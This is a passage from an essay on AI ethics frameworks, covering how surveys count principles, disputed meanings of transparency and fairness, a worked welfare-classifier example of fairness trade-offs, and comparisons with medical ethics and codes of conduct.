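Counting mentions shows which subjects drafters thought they had to address, and how this varied with time and employer. In Corrêa's collection, transparency was not among the ten most common principles of 2014 but led the list by 2018. Governments mentioned transparency most often, while companies most often mentioned reliability and civil society groups fairness. These differences are plausible, since reliability is also something customers pay for.

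The percentages depend heavily on how researchers define their categories. Hagendorff found "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" in 10 of his 21 documents. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only 6 of 84, partly because they counted inclusion under justice and fairness. That category also covered diversity, accessibility, legal remedies and the right to challenge a decision, so a document about wheelchair users and another about appeals against a computer's decision would both count as endorsing justice.

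Researchers also differ in how much text they require to count a principle as present. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, two of Jobin's co-authors, extended the survey to 116 documents for a Council of Europe committee. In the automated part of their *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), one keyword from a list was enough to mark a theme as present. That is far less than the paragraph Hagendorff required, and a keyword search cannot distinguish a promise from a passing remark.

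Human readers also make mistakes. In the first version of his study, Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 documents he reviewed discussed existential threats from AI, but one of them, the Asilomar Principles, calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

The number of frameworks that mention a principle also doesn't reflect how much thought or authority is behind each mention. A count gives equal weight to Microsoft's principles and the first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which Hagendorff measured at 75 and 108,092 words respectively.

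How often frameworks mention a principle may not reflect its moral priority. Hagendorff noticed that the most popular topics were ones for which engineers already had technical fixes or could develop them. For example, companies had released software for detecting bias, and researchers had methods for protecting personal data. The availability of these tools may explain much of the enthusiasm for fairness and privacy, but it explains less about responsibility, because no software can settle who should pay for an injury.

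### One word, several demands

As well as counting principles, Jobin and colleagues compared what drafters meant by each one. Transparency was the most popular principle, but its meaning was among the least settled. Some drafters wanted developers to disclose source code, while others asked for information about the data they used, the limits of a system, its likely effects or the money invested in it. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly favoured audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

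Drafters also valued transparency for different reasons. Most saw it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, some as a way to help meet legal requirements or win trust, and a few as a condition of democracy. The reason affects how much disclosure is enough. A company that wants its customers' trust can stop disclosing once they are satisfied, but citizens who want democratic control may need information that would make those customers less satisfied.

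The drafters also disagreed about who a principle concerns. They named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as responsible, and some disputed whether an AI system could itself be accountable. In principles about doing good, companies tended to stress benefits to customers, while the Montreal organisers included all sentient creatures.

In a preprint of their study, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) compare two definitions of transparency. The Chinese technology company Tencent called for audits of algorithms, a right for individuals to know about a system, and explanations of its decisions "when appropriate". The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers wanted developers to reveal the reasoning behind each decision and adapt the explanation to its audience, but did not mention audits.

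These differences could change whether a company counts as transparent. A lender that gives every rejected applicant a clear reason but keeps auditors out would meet PricewaterhouseCoopers' definition but not Tencent's. A lender that admits auditors but decides that individual explanations are not "appropriate" would meet Tencent's definition but not PricewaterhouseCoopers'. All four of the main counts would record PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tencent as supporters of transparency.

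Frameworks can differ even more sharply on privacy. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from Fjeld's study, in which a 2018 Chinese white paper presented AI as a way to learn more about people than they had consented to share. An Indian government discussion paper from the same year argued for a large public effort to make people aware enough to give real consent. By this account, an app that collects extra data without telling users could be acceptable under the first text but violate the second.

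### What the frameworks seldom mention

Only 14 of the 84 documents Jobin reviewed mentioned sustainability, 13 mentioned dignity and 6 mentioned solidarity. In the larger collection of 200, 22% mentioned sustainability, 19.5% labour rights and 6% children's rights. Hagendorff found that only one of 21 documents discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content.

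Some of these gaps are understandable. When drafters mentioned solidarity, they were usually writing about job losses. A global federation of trade unions and the South Korean government both asked for a strong social safety net. A software company cannot provide one, so drafters who wrote only for developers had some reason to leave solidarity out.

The neglect of energy use is harder to excuse, because developers decide how large a model to train and where to run it. Jobin and colleagues found the neglect of sustainability especially troubling given the computing power AI needs. The collections also contain few texts from the poorer countries where companies often hire people to label data, so the people who bear some of these burdens had little chance to get them included.

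### What agreement on a word is worth

Defenders of broad principles can point out that people have always cooperated without agreeing on fundamentals. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of this idea in 1995, using the term "incompletely theorised agreements". Judges on the same court may hold different theories of free speech and still agree that a particular protester should go free. If they had to agree on a theory first, they might never decide the case.

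The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about the work that led to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, and said they could do so provided nobody asked them why. In AI policy, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) used Sunstein's idea to argue that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about distant ones could support some of the same policies.

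AI frameworks can agree on what should be done while basing it on different principles, and counting principles tends to hide this agreement. Many drafters hold that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Some of those in Jobin's survey derived this from transparency and others from dignity, and Corrêa's team classified a similar idea under truthfulness. A count by principle puts these drafters under three headings, but they would probably all object to a chatbot that claims to be a nurse.

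*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that national AI strategies within the EU aligned strongly on regulatory and economic goals but diverged on "human-centric" principles. It also found that strategies in another region shared broad ethical values but differed on operational goals.

Critics reply that a word like "fairness" does not give people a practical norm to share. They can draw on the British philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested". His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People usually mean "democratic" as praise, but democracy has several parts, such as majority rule, equal participation and the power to remove a government. People rank these parts differently and can defend their rankings with good arguments. Defining the word won't settle their disagreement,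 because it doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

Companies, unions and governments all endorse fairness, but computer scientists have produced several conflicting definitions of a fair algorithm. If these groups rank the definitions differently, they will disagree when someone has to choose one to build a system.

Gallie thought that rivals who recognised that a word's meaning was contested might argue better, because each side would have to take the other's case seriously. He did not conclude that they should give up the word. By that standard, many AI frameworks fall short because they use "fairness" without giving the competing interpretations, so readers cannot see that its meaning is contested. When researchers then count these frameworks together, the total looks like consensus.

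Sunstein's argument also supports the frameworks less than it seems to. He distinguished agreement on a particular outcome, which doesn't require a shared theory, from agreement on an abstraction whose application remains open. Agreement on the rule about disclosing chatbots is of the first kind, but the four counts mostly measured the second. Abstract agreement can still be useful. People who write constitutions often settle on a phrase such as "freedom of speech" because they could never agree on every case, and courts later work out what it requires.

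Ienca and Vayena take a similar view of AI principles. They treat the five most common ones as a list of areas where governments may need to act. They expect the drafters' sharp disagreements over details to return when legislators write binding rules, so they want those rules to go through open democratic debate. People who draft a constitution can leave a phrase vague because they know that judges will have to interpret it, but under most voluntary frameworks, the company that builds the system interprets the wording.

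## Whether a principle can tell a developer what to do

How freely a company can interpret its own principles depends on their wording. A developer has much less room to interpret the Paris Declaration's promise of a shutdown mechanism than the statement that "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design".

### Action guidance

Philosophers call a text action-guiding when it helps someone choose between the options in front of them. One test is whether two competent readers, working separately, could list the same options as ruled out, even if they dislike the text or disagree about the theory behind it. The test applies to one decision at a time, because a text can settle one question and leave another open. A rule requiring that people know when they are dealing with a machine forbids a chatbot from posing as a nurse, but two readers might disagree about whether it forbids an email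 that a program drafted and a nurse signed.

Many AI principles cannot tell a developer what to do, according to Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. Almost everyone can accept a phrase such as "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to so little. They cite company pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons as an example of a principle that does guide people. Because that principle is precise, it is relevant to only one sector and many people reject it.

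*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) comes close to running the two-reader test, with AI models as the readers. Three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave. Their verdicts differed substantially, and the researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the text, not from carelessness. One response offered a home-school curriculum tailored to certain religious views. o3 found no scientific falsehoods in it, but the Model Spec doesn't make clear whether deliberately leaving out some of the science also breaks the duty to be factual. In another case, Claude 4 Sonnet passed a response that gave only educational examples of algorithms, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

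The Model Spec is far more detailed than a list of principles but still caused disagreement, so adding detail doesn't guarantee that readers will agree. However, the researchers were looking for weak points, and everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two methods, borrowed from American law, for making models' interpretations of rules more consistent. The first is to give models instructions based on the canons that judges use to interpret statutes, and the second is to rewrite rules repeatedly to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some promise.

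Readers can agree on what a text requires and still have good reason to reject it. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone's team object that some programs diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain themselves. A hospital that strictly followed the committee's rule would have to give up such a program, even if its patients preferred the more accurate diagnosis.

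### From principle to requirement

People get from a principle to a decision by specification and weighing. Specification turns a general principle into a rule definite enough to follow or break. Weighing means deciding how much each principle should count when two of them support different options. These methods come from medical ethics, where even the leading advocates of principles accept that principles are not enough without them.

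Suppose a bank uses a program to assess loan applications and accepts that "AI should be transparent". It first has to decide what transparency is for, and settles on letting rejected applicants challenge mistakes. From this it derives a rule that it must tell every rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. To make the rule measurable, it requires that each of them receive a letter within seven days naming the three factors that most lowered the score, in language that nine out of ten test readers can correctly restate. An auditor could then check a hundred letters and count how many fail to meet these requirements.

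The bank also has to weigh the principles of security and privacy when it decides how much detail to give. Naming the exact factors might help dishonest applicants trick the program, and a factor such as a spouse's debts might expose somebody else's finances. If the bank writes its decision into the rule as an exception, its staff won't have to weigh the same considerations again in the next case.

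Another bank could decide that transparency is for public oversight, report its program's error rates to a regulator and tell applicants nothing. Both banks can claim to satisfy "AI should be transparent", so agreeing on the principle gives no reason to prefer either bank's rule. Each bank has to justify its rule by arguing about who needs the information, why they need it and how much is enough.

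### One system and two meanings of "fair"

Two specifications of one principle, such as fairness, can differ so much that arithmetic prevents a system from meeting both. Suppose a city uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to choose which welfare claims to investigate. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B have broken the rules. In each group, the classifier catches 80% of the rule-breakers, and 80% of its flags are correct.

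| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breakers | 500 | 200 |
| Rule-breakers flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Rule-breakers missed | 100 | 40 |
| All flags, of which 80% are correct | 500 | 200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All honest claimants | 500 | 800 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 20% | 5% |

An honest person in group A is therefore four times as likely to be investigated as an honest person in group B, even though the programmers did not treat the groups differently. At 80% precision, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Group A has more rule-breakers to catch, so it also gets more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer honest people.

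Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest people the system flags. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who have broken the rules. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are correct. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rule-breakers the system misses.

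The formula follows from counting. Correct flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − p, the honest share of the group, gives the false positive rate. This rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Two groups with the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates.

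The city can argue that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have broken the rules, so an investigator has no reason to treat them differently. Rule-breakers in both groups are also equally likely to be caught. A critic can answer that honest people in group A are four times as likely to be investigated as honest people in group B. Both are right about the numbers, and both can cite the principle "AI should be fair", which rules out neither keeping the system nor scrapping it.

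The city could equalise the false positive rates, but each way of doing so has a drawback. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% precision, it would have to flag only 100 of A's 500 rule-breakers, along with 25 honest people. Rule-breakers in B would then be four times as likely to be caught as those in A. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging another 120 honest people there. Half of B's flags would then be wrong, and nobody in A would be better off.

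A more accurate classifier would help more. If precision rose to 95% in both groups and the system still caught 80% of rule-breakers in each, it would flag about 4% of honest people in A and 1% in B. Far fewer honest people would be flagged, but the ratio between the groups would still be four to one, because it depends only on their base rates of rule-breaking when precision and the catch rate are the same in both.

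*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It sets three conditions. Among people who receive a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group should turn out to have the property being predicted. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those two situations nearly holds. The theorem covers human judges as well as software, so the city could not avoid the problem by going back to caseworkers.

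### The same dispute in real systems

Researchers took up this problem after a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida, Chouldechova found that both were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a high-risk rating that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce some imbalance in the errors. A large imbalance remained even at the higher cutoff for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who had blamed ProPublica's choice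 of a low one.

The base rates are open to dispute. My example specifies who broke the rules, but real data on reoffending usually come from arrest records, and arrests also depend on where the police look.

 

The consequences of a flag also matter. Chouldechova limits her analysis to uses where a high score brings a harsher penalty, and notes that some American officials use risk scores to decide who should get help. If the city in the example offered flagged claimants free advice instead of investigating them, the 100 honest people flagged in group A would have little reason to object, and the critic would have a much weaker case even though the numbers were identical. This supports her view that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

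Amsterdam tried to build a fair version of almost exactly this system. According to the City of Amsterdam, its program, Smart Check, used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. Tests showed bias, so the city revised the program and ran a pilot from April to July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) recounts that some biases remained, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system.

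The principle that AI should be fair was not enough for the city to decide to stop. The city also needed a measure of bias and a willingness to act on the result. Even so, people who followed the project disagreed about what fairness required. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Paul de Koning, a consultant who worked on the project, saw progress towards a fairer welfare system, while the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart saw a risk to claimants' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

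### Conflicts between principles

Fairness can conflict with itself, but developers more often face a conflict between two different principles. Whittlestone and colleagues call this a tension, by which they mean any conflict between important values or goals where it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. They single out four:

- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
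- making predictions more accurate, against fair and equal treatment
- personalising services, against solidarity and citizenship
- automating tasks for convenience, against self-actualisation and dignity

The word "appears" in their definition matters because some tensions are real trade-offs and others only reflect the current state of technology or institutions. In a real trade-off, someone has to decide which value gives way. Whittlestone's team regard this as a political decision that calls for wide public involvement, and warn that cost-benefit figures often hide value judgements. When the conflict is only practical, research may make it possible to get more of both values. The developer then has to choose between making the trade-off now to get the benefits sooner and waiting for a better solution.

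One of their examples is Google DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on detecting acute kidney injury early. The project needed patient records, so better diagnosis seemed to conflict with privacy. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law in how it shared about 1.6 million records. The trust agreed to change its practices and kept using the app. Much of the apparent conflict had therefore come from how the trust handled the data, and it did not have to choose between better diagnosis and privacy.

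When a framework names a tension between principles, a developer can see which question to answer, even though naming the tension does not resolve it. A developer can't get this from a list of principles that never mentions conflict.

### Attempts to close the gap

One response to vague principles is to write more detailed guidance. Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, reviewed 91 sets of guidelines and grouped their recommendations for people who build or use AI under 11 principles. Under transparency, for example, organisations should document how their systems reach certain decisions, be able to reproduce those decisions for an audit, and be able to trace where, how and when data was captured. Two readers could probably agree on whether a company had done these things.

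Other items are looser. Organisations should explain their systems' decisions "whenever possible" and clearly identify any conflict between performance and explainability, but the compilation gives no rule for choosing between the two.

Ryan and Stahl say that they do not endorse all of this guidance, justify it or check it for consistency, so a developer who follows the whole list may find that items conflict. Under one item, systems should collect little or no personal data, but the city in the fairness example could only have discovered its unequal error rates by knowing which group each claimant belonged to. A developer who wants both privacy and a check for bias still has to weigh one against the other.

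*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) focuses on how people draft principles, and addresses governments more than developers. Stix recommends that drafters first study the technology, the law and public understanding, then consult widely before, during and after writing, and supply tools for putting the text into practice. For example, a principle that AI should not unduly influence human agency is too broad to act on. A preliminary study might give lawmakers a specific gap to fill by showing that people lack tools for recognising synthetic audio and video, and that a Californian law requires bots to identify themselves but does not cover everything an AI system produces.

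Stix cites the European expert group's guidelines as evidence that principles can be actionable. Their seven key requirements became the basis for the obligations that the European Commission proposed in 2020 for high-risk systems. This shows that officials could use the text, but not that an engineer could. She also recognises that better procedure will not remove every disagreement over what a word such as "fairness" means.

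The European group's checklist for developers was tested through surveys and 50 in-depth interviews with companies, and the group published a revised version in 2020. Other kinds of assessment tool include software that measures bias, templates for documenting data, and trust marks, which certify that a system or company meets set criteria.

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of these tools, which held 938 entries in July 2025, including 24 trust marks. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and training materials were the rarest type. The trust marks mostly covered testing and monitoring, with much less on planning a system or collecting its data.

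That late focus is a serious weakness. By the time an auditor tests the city's classifier, somebody has already decided what counts as breaking the rules, which past cases to train it on and whether a flag should lead to an investigation. Changing any of these decisions once the system is finished may be expensive or impossible.

The study counts tools under the OECD's own labels and does not test whether they work, so a large number of fairness tools is not evidence of fairer systems. Even software that measured bias perfectly would show only that the city's flags are equally precise and its false positive rates are unequal, and someone would still have to decide which matters more.

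*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes to make such decisions binding on the development team. At each stage, from collecting data to monitoring a finished product, a system would have to pass "gates" consisting of numerical thresholds for performance and safety, checks on law and rights, and budgets for carbon and water. A system that missed a threshold could not move forward. Such a rule would easily pass the two-reader test, but the paper has only a plan for evaluating the gates and no results yet. A team would also have to choose its thresholds with care. If it required exactly equal precision and error rates across groups, no useful but imperfect classifier could pass when base rates differ. Requiring only one of the two would mean taking a side in the dispute over fairness, and the team would have to justify that choice.

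### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, rejects the assumption behind all this work that principles are worth repairing. He calls principles meaningless, because people can define contested words to suit plans they have already made, and gives the example of the oil and gas industry promoting AI in the name of sustainability. He calls them isolated, because they enter companies and university courses that mostly ignore ethics, and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He also believes the effort spent on principles takes money and expertise away from better work.

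Two studies that Munn cites support part of his case. In one, researchers led by Andrew McNamara asked software engineering students and professional developers to make ethical decisions. Those told to consider the ACM's code of ethics decided no differently from a control group. In the other, a team led by Ville Vakkuri interviewed people at five companies involved in AI development. All of them said that ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but the answers suggest that people can accept a principle without acting on it.

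The philosopher Björn Lundgren replied that Munn had chosen weak guidelines and drawn too broad a conclusion from them. People who disagree about the definition of privacy still agree about many violations of it, and a guideline can cover those cases or adopt the strictest definition. Lundgren also argued that vagueness sometimes has a purpose. If a system cannot satisfy every measure of fairness, and different measures suit different uses, a general principle can state the value while a more detailed guideline can require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people what they chose.

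This is a good answer to the problem of the two groups, because two readers who disagree about fairness can still agree on whether the city has named a measure, given its reasons and published the results. However, the city would still choose the measure, and the people affected might have no way to avoid its choice. Lundgren suggests that users who know what a developer chose can decide whether to use the product, but a welfare claimant cannot take a claim to another city.

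Some of his other examples are less convincing. He regards a requirement to inform people in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner" as definite enough to check, though two reasonable readers could disagree about whether a leaflet meets it. Another guideline he quotes gives hospitals some help but recruiters almost none. It says that accuracy may matter more than explainability in healthcare, that explainability matters more in policing, and that both matter about equally in recruitment.

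Lundgren also says that Munn's alternatives, such as audits and consulting the people affected, are already in many guidelines. Munn could answer that putting them in a guideline does not make anyone carry them out. But his alternatives also rely on principles. He praises researchers who responded to errors in facial analysis by building a dataset balanced by gender and skin type. They first had to think that a program might be unfair if it failed some groups more often than others. A concern for average accuracy would not have led them to compare those groups.

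Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, accepts that it is hard to derive rules from principles, but argues that principles also shape a profession's culture. Developers who think only about efficiency will approach a diagnostic program differently from colleagues who also consider inclusivity and explainability. No rulebook covers every decision, and people who don't share a rule's purpose tend to resent it and do the minimum to comply. She therefore wants principles alongside regulation.

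The McNamara experiment does not refute this, because reading a code once is different from spending years among colleagues who take it seriously. The interviews are a bigger problem for Seger, since those developers already knew the vocabulary and it had not changed how they worked. Her best evidence that a principle can change a profession comes from medicine, where doctors once assumed they knew best and now expect to ask for a patient's consent.

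## Why principles worked in medicine and whether they can work in AI

People usually cite medicine as evidence that principles can change how a profession behaves, and many AI principles come from it. AI4People, the committee that influenced the European guidelines, took four of its five principles from medical ethics and added explicability. But review boards, funding conditions and lawsuits also pushed doctors and medical researchers to change their conduct, and AI developers may not face anything similar.

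### How medicine got its principles

From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The study ended only after a journalist exposed it. American doctors had adopted a code of ethics in 1847, and American judges had written the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The Nuremberg Code begins by requiring voluntary consent.

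Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to set up review boards, and it created a commission to identify the principles that such research should follow. The government published the commission's Belmont Report in 1979. It set out three principles, all of which the Tuskegee doctors had violated. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits. Justice requires them to choose participants fairly, so that the burdens don't fall on people merely because they are poor or easy to reach.

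While drafting much of the Belmont Report, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp was also writing a textbook with James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) covered all of medicine and used four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. None automatically outranks the others. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, for example, autonomy supports accepting the refusal and beneficence supports giving the blood. Doctors in most Western countries now follow a more specific rule, that a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. This method, which makes a few general principles specific and weighs them case by case, is called principlism.

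The name came from two critics, Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who argued in 1990 that the four principles were little more than headings for topics worth remembering. Two people could accept all four and still have no method for settling a dispute. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the Belmont commission, had a related worry. He recalled that the commissioners usually agreed on whether an experiment was acceptable but gave different reasons. The principles therefore partly summarised judgements already made about cases. Groups writing AI principles have mostly started with general values and left the cases for later.

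Review boards made the medical principles enforceable. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* on a newer kind of review explains that an American institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, refuse it or require changes. In 1981 federal health officials rewrote their regulations in light of the Belmont Report, and in 1991 more than a dozen departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations as the Common Rule. The government can also punish a whole institution. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

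Congress made ethics review boards compulsory five years before the Belmont Report. The report's principles gave board members a shared vocabulary for decisions they already had the power to make. The results have still been uneven. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that for some researchers, ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before the work can start.

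### Mittelstadt's comparison

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, who studies data ethics at Oxford, finds that AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He concludes that AI principles may not succeed as they did in medicine and that people should hesitate to celebrate agreement on them, though he does not conclude that they are worthless.

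Doctors owe their patients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own, and both sides want the patient to get better. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. If a company builds a program to screen insurance claims, the insurer wants to pay less, the claimant wants to be paid, and the company's directors answer to its shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions in AI therefore become a competition between interests, whereas doctors and patients can cooperate.

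He anticipates the reply that hospitals and drug companies need money too, and answers that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. But if regulation protects the patients, the shared aim matters less than he suggests. The Belmont Report supports this objection. The commission wrote it for researchers, who want knowledge and may harm participants to get it, as they did at Tuskegee. Medical principles acquired legal force in research, the part of medicine where aims conflict most, because a board could refuse permission for a study.

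The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, but it does not oblige developers to put users' interests ahead of their own, as a doctor is expected to do for a patient. Mittelstadt is still right that this duty is missing, though the example of medical research shows that a field can protect people without one.

**Professional history and norms.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what good practice requires, and some of medicine's worst failures led to specific duties. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits. They may never see the people their decisions affect, and a large team may have no one who understands the whole system. Mittelstadt describes the ACM and IEEE codes as short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's, which includes detailed opinions on many kinds of practice.

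Medicine's long history did not protect the men at Tuskegee, however. Mittelstadt himself presents principlism as a correction to the Hippocratic tradition, and he notes that the 1847 code emphasised a paternalistic duty to do good, while respect for autonomy gained ground much later. The federal government rewrote its regulations only nine years after the Tuskegee study was exposed. Computing is not especially young either, since the ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972, the year the study ended. Half a century later, a programmer in most countries still needs no licence, so the lack of institutions to apply the norms seems a better explanation than the lack of time to develop them.

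**Methods of translation.** Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles. They follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees, accreditation bodies and professional boards have developed over many cases. AI developers can use methods such as value-sensitive design, in which a team identifies the people a product will affect and considers their values throughout the design. Mittelstadt objects that researchers have tested these methods mainly in universities. Developers can use them to bring values into the discussion but not to show how far the finished product reflects those values, and a company in a hurry can drop the methods to save money.

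Medicine also started without proven methods. Congress made review boards compulsory before anyone had shown that they worked, and in 2010 Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, pointed out that there was still little evidence of how well they protected research participants. Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis raise a different objection, based on fieldwork in three AI start-ups. They reject the idea that principles exist first and developers then apply them, because the developers they studied kept revising their understanding of a principle as they worked.

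Developers are now translating principles on a large scale in the instruction files they write for coding agents, a setting Mittelstadt could not have foreseen. Many programmers give work to these agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 open-source projects. It used two language models to find passages that matched any of Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, and found at least one in 39.4% of the files.

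The instructions are much more specific than the principles. Accountability usually became a rule that a human must approve the agent's actions. Transparency became a rule that the agent must explain its work and report it honestly, and fairness became support for disabled users and for other languages. But Gao's team counted any instruction that matched a principle, whatever the reason for it, and some are just good engineering practice. The instructions also mostly concern developers and project maintainers, and seldom society at large. Nobody has tested whether the agents obey them. Mittelstadt's premise therefore needs amending, because AI developers do have methods for translating principles into practice, but still have little proof that those methods work.

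A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. Mittelstadt points out that professional bodies such as the ACM and the IEEE can do little more than expel a member, who can still write software. In 2019, he found no comparable legal mechanism for accountability in AI, outside areas such as data protection.

A drug company may be a better comparison for an AI company than a doctor is. Drug companies owe patients no fiduciary duty, but they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence. Society can hold a firm accountable for its products without first making its chemists join a profession and swear an oath. Mittelstadt would accept much of this, since he wants AI ethics to address organisations as well as individuals and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems first.

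Mittelstadt's premise that AI lacks legal and professional accountability is the one that new law has changed most. California has a law on frontier safety frameworks, and the AI Act gives European authorities power over companies and their products, although its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The professional half of the premise still holds because no board can strike off an AI developer, but that matters less if firms can be held accountable. Since outside pressure helped medicine overcome conflicting aims and inadequate old norms, Mittelstadt's argument depends mostly on the lack of legal accountability, and it will weaken to the extent that the new laws are enforced.

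### Do codes change decisions?

Mittelstadt cites a 2010 meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of unethical decisions at work. It found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment with the ACM's code that Munn cites. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. In each of 11 short scenarios, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted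 on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. They told 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone of the company's culture was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result for students.

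Despite this result, Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was admirable of the ACM to keep its code up to date.

The result is narrower than it sounds, partly because the control group also heard that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore compared a code with a general appeal to ethics, and both may have had some influence. Some questions were also too easy for a code to matter. In one, a developer could stay late at the office or copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home. About 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late.

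The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code (71%) chose the first option, against 28 of the 56 without it (50%). With 11 scenarios, a gap like that can easily arise by chance, so the researchers used a stricter statistical test. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and none of them risked dismissal for breaking the code.

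One result suggests that ethics may be better taught through real scandals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned that case afterwards said they would write such software, while the other students were more willing. The researchers could not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Still, the result fits the history of medicine, where Tuskegee did more to change the rules than the codes that preceded it.

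No one seems to have published a direct replication. The experiment was modelled on a 1998 study of business students by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, which also found no effect. McNamara and his co-authors list several other experiments in which people who saw a code made fewer unethical decisions, so the evidence from outside software is mixed.

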